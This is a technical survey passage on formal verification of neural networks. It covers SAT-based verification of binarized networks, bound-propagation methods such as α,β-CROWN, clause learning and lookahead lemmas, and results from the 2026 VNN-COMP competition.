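Jia and Rinard avoided the counter clauses by changing the SAT solver itself. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each cardinality constraint directly and counts how many of its literals are known to be true or false. Once D literals are true, the output must be true. If the output is true and n - D literals are false, all the others must be true. These deductions extend unit propagation, and clause learning still works. On one set of 40 MNIST queries, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds on average, while MiniSat, the solver it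 extends, took 226 seconds using the counter encoding.

The change does complicate proof checking, because a checker for MiniSatCS would have to understand cardinality constraints as well as resolution steps.

Changes to training had an even larger effect. A weight of zero removes a literal from the count, so sparse networks are easier to verify. The usual way to get them is to set small weights to zero, but in convolutional networks this leaves the early layers dense. Jia and Rinard's method, BinMask, separately learns the signs of the weights and which weights to keep, and it spreads the zeros more evenly. They compared two small MNIST networks with a similar proportion of zeros overall and nearly equal accuracy, 97.59% for the usual method and 97.35% for BinMask. In the first layer, 16% of the weights were zero with the usual method and 91% with BinMask. Mean solving time fell from 756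 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

Larger networks also needed low thresholds, so that a few true literals could determine a neuron's output. Jia and Rinard penalized high thresholds during training, which reduced the mean threshold on a larger MNIST network from 148 to 2.7. Without the penalty, 65% of the queries reached the one-hour limit. With it, the mean solving time was 0.005 seconds, but accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%, although it made the network harder to attack.

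Jia and Rinard then compared their binarized networks with published results for real-valued networks with the same layers, which Xiao and colleagues had also trained to be easy to verify. Each cell in the table gives the binarized network's result first. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an image counts as proved robust only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier finishes in time.

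| Dataset and largest pixel change | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 / 157 | 97.46% / 98.95% | 91.68% / 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 / 204 | 96.36% / 97.54% | 77.59% / 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 / 366 | 47.35% / 61.41% | 30.49% / 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 / 422 | 35.00% / 42.81% | 22.55% / 19.8% |

The times come from separate experiments, so their ratios are rough, but hardware cannot explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. The robustness figures are less favourable to the binarized networks than they look, because in the second row the verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images for the real-valued network, and some of those images may well be robust. For a smaller pair of networks with few timeouts, the real-valued one was ahead by 80.68% to 66.42%.

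Exact verification also showed how much a failed attack can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 network withstood a standard gradient-based attack on 22.79% of the test images, but exact verification found it robust on only 11.13%. Such attacks follow the slope of the network's output, which gives them little guidance in a binarized network because the sign function is flat almost everywhere.

### Real-valued inputs and mixed networks

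A purely Boolean method has to simplify images first, because their pixels are not limited to +1 and -1. Narodytska and colleagues let the network binarize the pixels, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jia and Rinard round pixel values to multiples of a fixed step. For MNIST the step is 0.61, which leaves at most three levels per pixel. Since allowed changes of up to 0.3 in either direction span less than one step, each pixel can take at most two rounded values, and one Boolean variable can represent it. Some of the speed therefore comes from discarding detail before the network processes the image. Jia and Rinard report that the few step sizes they tried made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

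Many practical designs keep some layers real-valued to preserve accuracy, and a SAT solver cannot readily handle those. Amir and colleagues therefore extended Marabou with the sign function. A case split now fixes a neuron's output as +1 or -1. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the linear relaxation of its output f is:

-1 ≤ f ≤ 1,  f ≤ 1 - 2z/l,  f ≥ 2z/u - 1

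Because the sign function jumps at z = 0, these inequalities allow every value of f from -1 to 1 there, however close together l and u are. The triangle around a ReLU, by contrast, gets shorter as the bounds tighten. This may be why the relaxation helped so little that using it to compute bounds before the search made the solver slightly slower overall.

The extended Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries on a nearly fully binarized MNIST network with 90% accuracy, using eight cores and up to 5,000 seconds per query. The second test used an XNOR-Net, which mixes binarized and real-valued parts, with 71% accuracy on a set of clothing images. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each, averaging nine seconds for the 138 proofs and about 22 minutes for the 65 counterexamples. Amir and colleagues did not compare their solver with the SAT-based tools.

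This flexibility brings back floating-point arithmetic. It also adds a small approximation, because a linear program cannot express z < 0 and the solver must use z ≤ -ε for some tiny ε. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) explores another alternative to SAT, using optimisation solvers.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent test on larger binarized networks from the yearly competition. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark contains three networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, almost all of them binary. Two also use real-valued batch normalisation and recognise about 95% and 96% of German traffic signs. The third has only binary parameters and recognises 82%, though it also works with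 smaller images. The benchmark tests each network on three images at five perturbation sizes, for a total of 45 queries with a limit of eight minutes each.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, found 36 counterexamples. Two other entrants, Vibecheck and PyRAT, found 22 and 1. No tool proved a single property.

These results don't show that binarized networks are too hard to verify. The nine queries that α,β-CROWN left open may also have counterexamples, in which case the properties were false, and none of the 13 entrants was a SAT-based tool for binarized networks. Size alone would not rule out such a tool. Judging by its layers, Jia and Rinard's larger CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million weights, more than any of the traffic-sign networks. However, training had set about 90% of that network's weights to zero and kept its thresholds low, and the description of the traffic-sign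 networks mentions no comparable training.

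## Bound propagation compared with solver-based verification

α,β-CROWN, the tool that found the most counterexamples on the traffic-sign networks, makes a different trade-off from Marabou. Marabou's simplex engine solves the linear relaxation of each subproblem exactly, but it works through its pivots one after another. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for thousands of subproblems at once. Its bounds are usually looser, so the search may need more case splits, but each subproblem costs much less.

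In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) ran Marabou and α,β-CROWN on different networks and hardware. Their averages work out to about 12 subproblems per second for Marabou on ACAS Xu, using four CPU cores, and about 500 per second for α,β-CROWN on a much larger image classifier, using a GPU and 96 cores.

### Substituting backwards

CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, dates from 2018. To find an upper bound on an output, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs. It replaces each positively weighted ReLU with the upper line of Planet's triangle, and each negatively weighted one with a line below the ReLU. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. It then sets each input to the end of its range that makes the sum largest.

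In the running example, with x in [-1, 1], one step is enough. It adds the same two upper lines that Planet uses, so it also gives y ≤ 1, but without solving a linear program.

For a lower bound, a linear program can use both lower sides of Planet's triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but substitution can use only one line, a ≥ αz, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives y ≥ (α₁ - α₂)x. With slopes of 1 and 0, the bound is -1, but with equal slopes it is 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN tunes the slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Since every allowed slope gives a valid bound, it can stop tuning at any time.

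After a case split, the bounds should also reflect the new constraint. Suppose the search makes a active, so x ≥ 0. Substitution over the original range still gives only -x ≤ 1 for the input of b. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the split constraint:

-x ≤ -x + βx, for any β ≥ 0

This holds because x is not negative in this half of the search. With β = 1, the right side is 0, so b must be inactive. The same gradient method tunes β.

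### One search scheme

α,β-CROWN uses these bounds in branch and bound. If the bounds on a subproblem exclude every forbidden output, the search closes it. Otherwise, it makes a case split and bounds each half. Davis and Wu credit Bunel and colleagues, whose first paper on the subject appeared in 2018, with the first unified version of this procedure for neural networks.

An SMT solver for ReLU networks also runs a branch-and-bound loop, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* treats both it and bound-propagation verifiers as branch and bound. The SMT solver's guesses are case splits, its theory solver computes the bounds, and a conflict is a subproblem that the bounds rule out. The designs differ in how they check a subproblem and in what they keep afterwards. When a CDCL(T) solver closes a branch, it learns a clause that may close other branches, which plain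 branch and bound does not do.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of current tools. Ladner and colleagues describe its 2026 rules, under which a correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so a tool can score at most 2,400 across the main track's 24 benchmarks.

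Developers set their own tools' parameters and choose among three cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU.

| Tool | Score | UNSAT answers | SAT answers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
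| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

All four combine some form of bound propagation with case splits. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Marabou did not enter. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools for the previous year, and Marabou is not among them. Marabou therefore has no recent result under the same conditions.

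The closest available comparison uses ACAS Xu, a benchmark on which both kinds of verifier have been run. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries, 139 of them UNSAT, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT took less than three seconds, excluding start-up, for each of the first 45 queries. Judging by their order, these queries concern the property that Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks. Newer hardware explains part of that difference.

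PICID solved 154 of 180 ACAS Xu queries using 16 CPU cores and no GPU. The verifiers ran on different hardware and may also have split the queries differently. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can halve the range of an input instead of fixing a ReLU phase, and PyRAT has this option for small networks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how to search over phases.

PICID also writes proofs, which the competition does not require. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, but they accept an UNSAT answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 queries about vision transformers, the tool ACT answered UNSAT every time, while α,β-CROWN gave that answer for 123. The benchmark's creators had already removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to find one that contradicted ACT. On another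 image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. All 200 of ACT's UNSAT answers may be right, but nobody can confirm them without proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Clause learning on top of bound propagation

NeuralSAT tests whether clause learning still helps when bounds are quick to compute. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) describe it as a CDCL search over ReLU phases that learns clauses and restarts, as SAT solvers do. Its theory solver combines linear programming with the bound propagation library used by α,β-CROWN. After each choice of phase, the theory solver checks whether a forbidden output is still possible and fixes any phases that the new bounds determine.

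Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex lost the benefits of clause learning by moving the choice of phases into the theory solver. This criticism fits Reluplex better than Planet, which did learn conflict clauses.

Their main experiment used 60 queries on CIFAR-10 networks that neither α,β-CROWN nor another leading tool could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment shows that restarts help a solver that learns, but not whether learning itself helps. α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses at the time, solved all 60.

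Duong and colleagues also calculate that a clause with 16 literals, in a network of 62,464 neurons, excludes 2^62,448 phase patterns. That is only one pattern in 65,536, and the network's arithmetic already rules out most patterns, so the figure gives little indication of how much work the clause saves.

In the 2026 competition, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties came from SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. The other eight came from SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The organisers count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so it is unclear which caused the penalties. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on both benchmarks. If it had left those 94 queries unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third.

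### Cuts and lookahead lemmas

α,β-CROWN now learns from conflicts too, through a method called BICCOS. For each ReLU, a variable r is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the search refutes a subproblem in which the ReLUs in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive. BICCOS then adds the inequality, or cut:

(sum of r over P) - (sum of r over N) ≤ |P| - 1

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. In the running example, refuting "a inactive, b active" gives r_b - r_a ≤ 0, which is the clause "a is active or b is inactive" in another form. A SAT solver can draw a conclusion from this clause only after one of the two phases is fixed. In a linear relaxation, r may take any value between 0 and 1, so the cut can tighten bounds before either split.

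BICCOS and PICID derive new facts only after a conflict, whereas Davis and Wu look for useful facts before the search starts. They fix each unstable ReLU in each phase in turn, run a quick bounding pass, and record what follows. If a phase is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other one. If fixing the ReLU in a phase forces the phase of a second ReLU, the solver records an implication, such as "if a is active, b is inactive" in the running example.

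A SAT solver applies these lemmas at every subproblem, often closing it before the verifier computes any bounds. The lemmas also shorten conflict clauses by removing choices that follow from the others. When the search permanently fixes new phases, the solver can repeat the lookahead and find more lemmas.

Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou with PICID and to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. Each cell below gives the result without lookahead lemmas, then the result with them.

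| Verifier and benchmark | UNSAT answers | Timeouts | Mean subproblems for UNSAT | Mean seconds for UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 / 124 | 40 / 15 | 1,724 / 795 | 142.2 / 75.6 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 / 137 | 122 / 85 | 16 / 13 | 12.8 / 37.7 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 / 266 | 238 / 235 | 3,983 / 2,309 | 42.5 / 25.9 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B | 95 / 97 | 35 / 33 | 9,096 / 2,652 | 17.9 / 16.1 |
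| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 / 135 | 26 / 22 | 1,684 / 1,763 | 31.0 / 30.0 |

The lemmas helped Marabou much more than α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN had fewer timeouts left to remove, but the CIFAR row suggests another reason. On CIFAR, α,β-CROWN's subproblems fell by 71% but its time fell by only 10%. The lookahead took about four seconds per query, and a GPU handles subproblems so quickly that avoiding them saves little time. On ACAS Xu, Marabou's subproblems fell by 54% and its time by 47%. These averages cover slightly different sets of queries, because each tool solved more with the lemmas, but they suggest that learning helps most when each check is slow.

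As with PICID, the gain was mainly in proofs. On SafeNLP, Marabou found 575 counterexamples with the lemmas and 596 without them. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to chance changes in the search order.

### Reusing clauses across queries

The March 2026 study of learned conflicts measured how much time Marabou saves on three tasks by reusing clauses in narrower queries. One task was to find the largest safe pixel change around each of 1,000 MNIST images. Reuse cut the mean time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images finished within the time limit from 160 to 185.

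The second task came from training a network to certify a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, Marabou halved its input region and tried again, and the smaller queries inherited the clauses. On 491 such queries, the mean time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92, although Marabou recorded only about eight clauses per query.

The third task was to find a small set of pixels that by itself guarantees a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For those, the average set shrank from 849 pixels to 844, a negligible gain.

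### What makes a query hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable and so avoids most splits.

A benchmark of seven-layer image classifiers was much harder, even though their developers had trained them to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 queries, or 63%, and no tool did better. The benchmark overstates how hard these networks are to verify, because its creator chose to include 18 queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds. Across 60,000 queries on the same networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5%.

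In those 60,000 queries, a larger input region did not always make verification harder. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of queries for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider one. At 8/255, the rate was 1.3% for both. Training against larger changes probably leaves fewer ReLUs unstable, but it reduced the standard network's accuracy from 84% to 57%. This is consistent with the Reluplex results, which came from enlarging the input region while keeping the network fixed.

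ReluSplitter, another competition benchmark, isolates the effect of instability. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) can become

ReLU(z - 2) - ReLU(2 - z) + 2

which still equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, a mix of original and rewritten networks. NeuralSAT solved 108. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation without any case splits, solved 52.

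### Boolean formulas written as networks

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests almost nothing except combinatorial search. Its creator converted 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable and each with 2 to 100 variables, into networks with one hidden layer. The construction follows the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause holds, and the second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0.

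Bounds alone are of little use here because a linear relaxation that allows two points also allows every point between them. The relaxation must allow each variable to be 0 or 1 with the second output at 0, so it also allows ½, the value that caused a problem in the original hardness proof. Excluding ½ requires case splits.

SuperSimple nevertheless returned UNSAT for 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, and it received penalties on 14 other queries. Rounding may explain both results. The correct lower bound on the second output is 0, so a tiny upward error would make the bound positive and look like a proof of unsatisfiability.

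α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a fourth tool, Bright, solved all 100 queries. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 39 of the unsatisfiable cases, and two other tools found every counterexample and proved nothing. NeuralSAT's clause learning gave it no visible advantage over the other three leaders, but the formulas are too small to reveal one. A modern SAT solver, given the original formulas, would typically need a fraction of a second for each.
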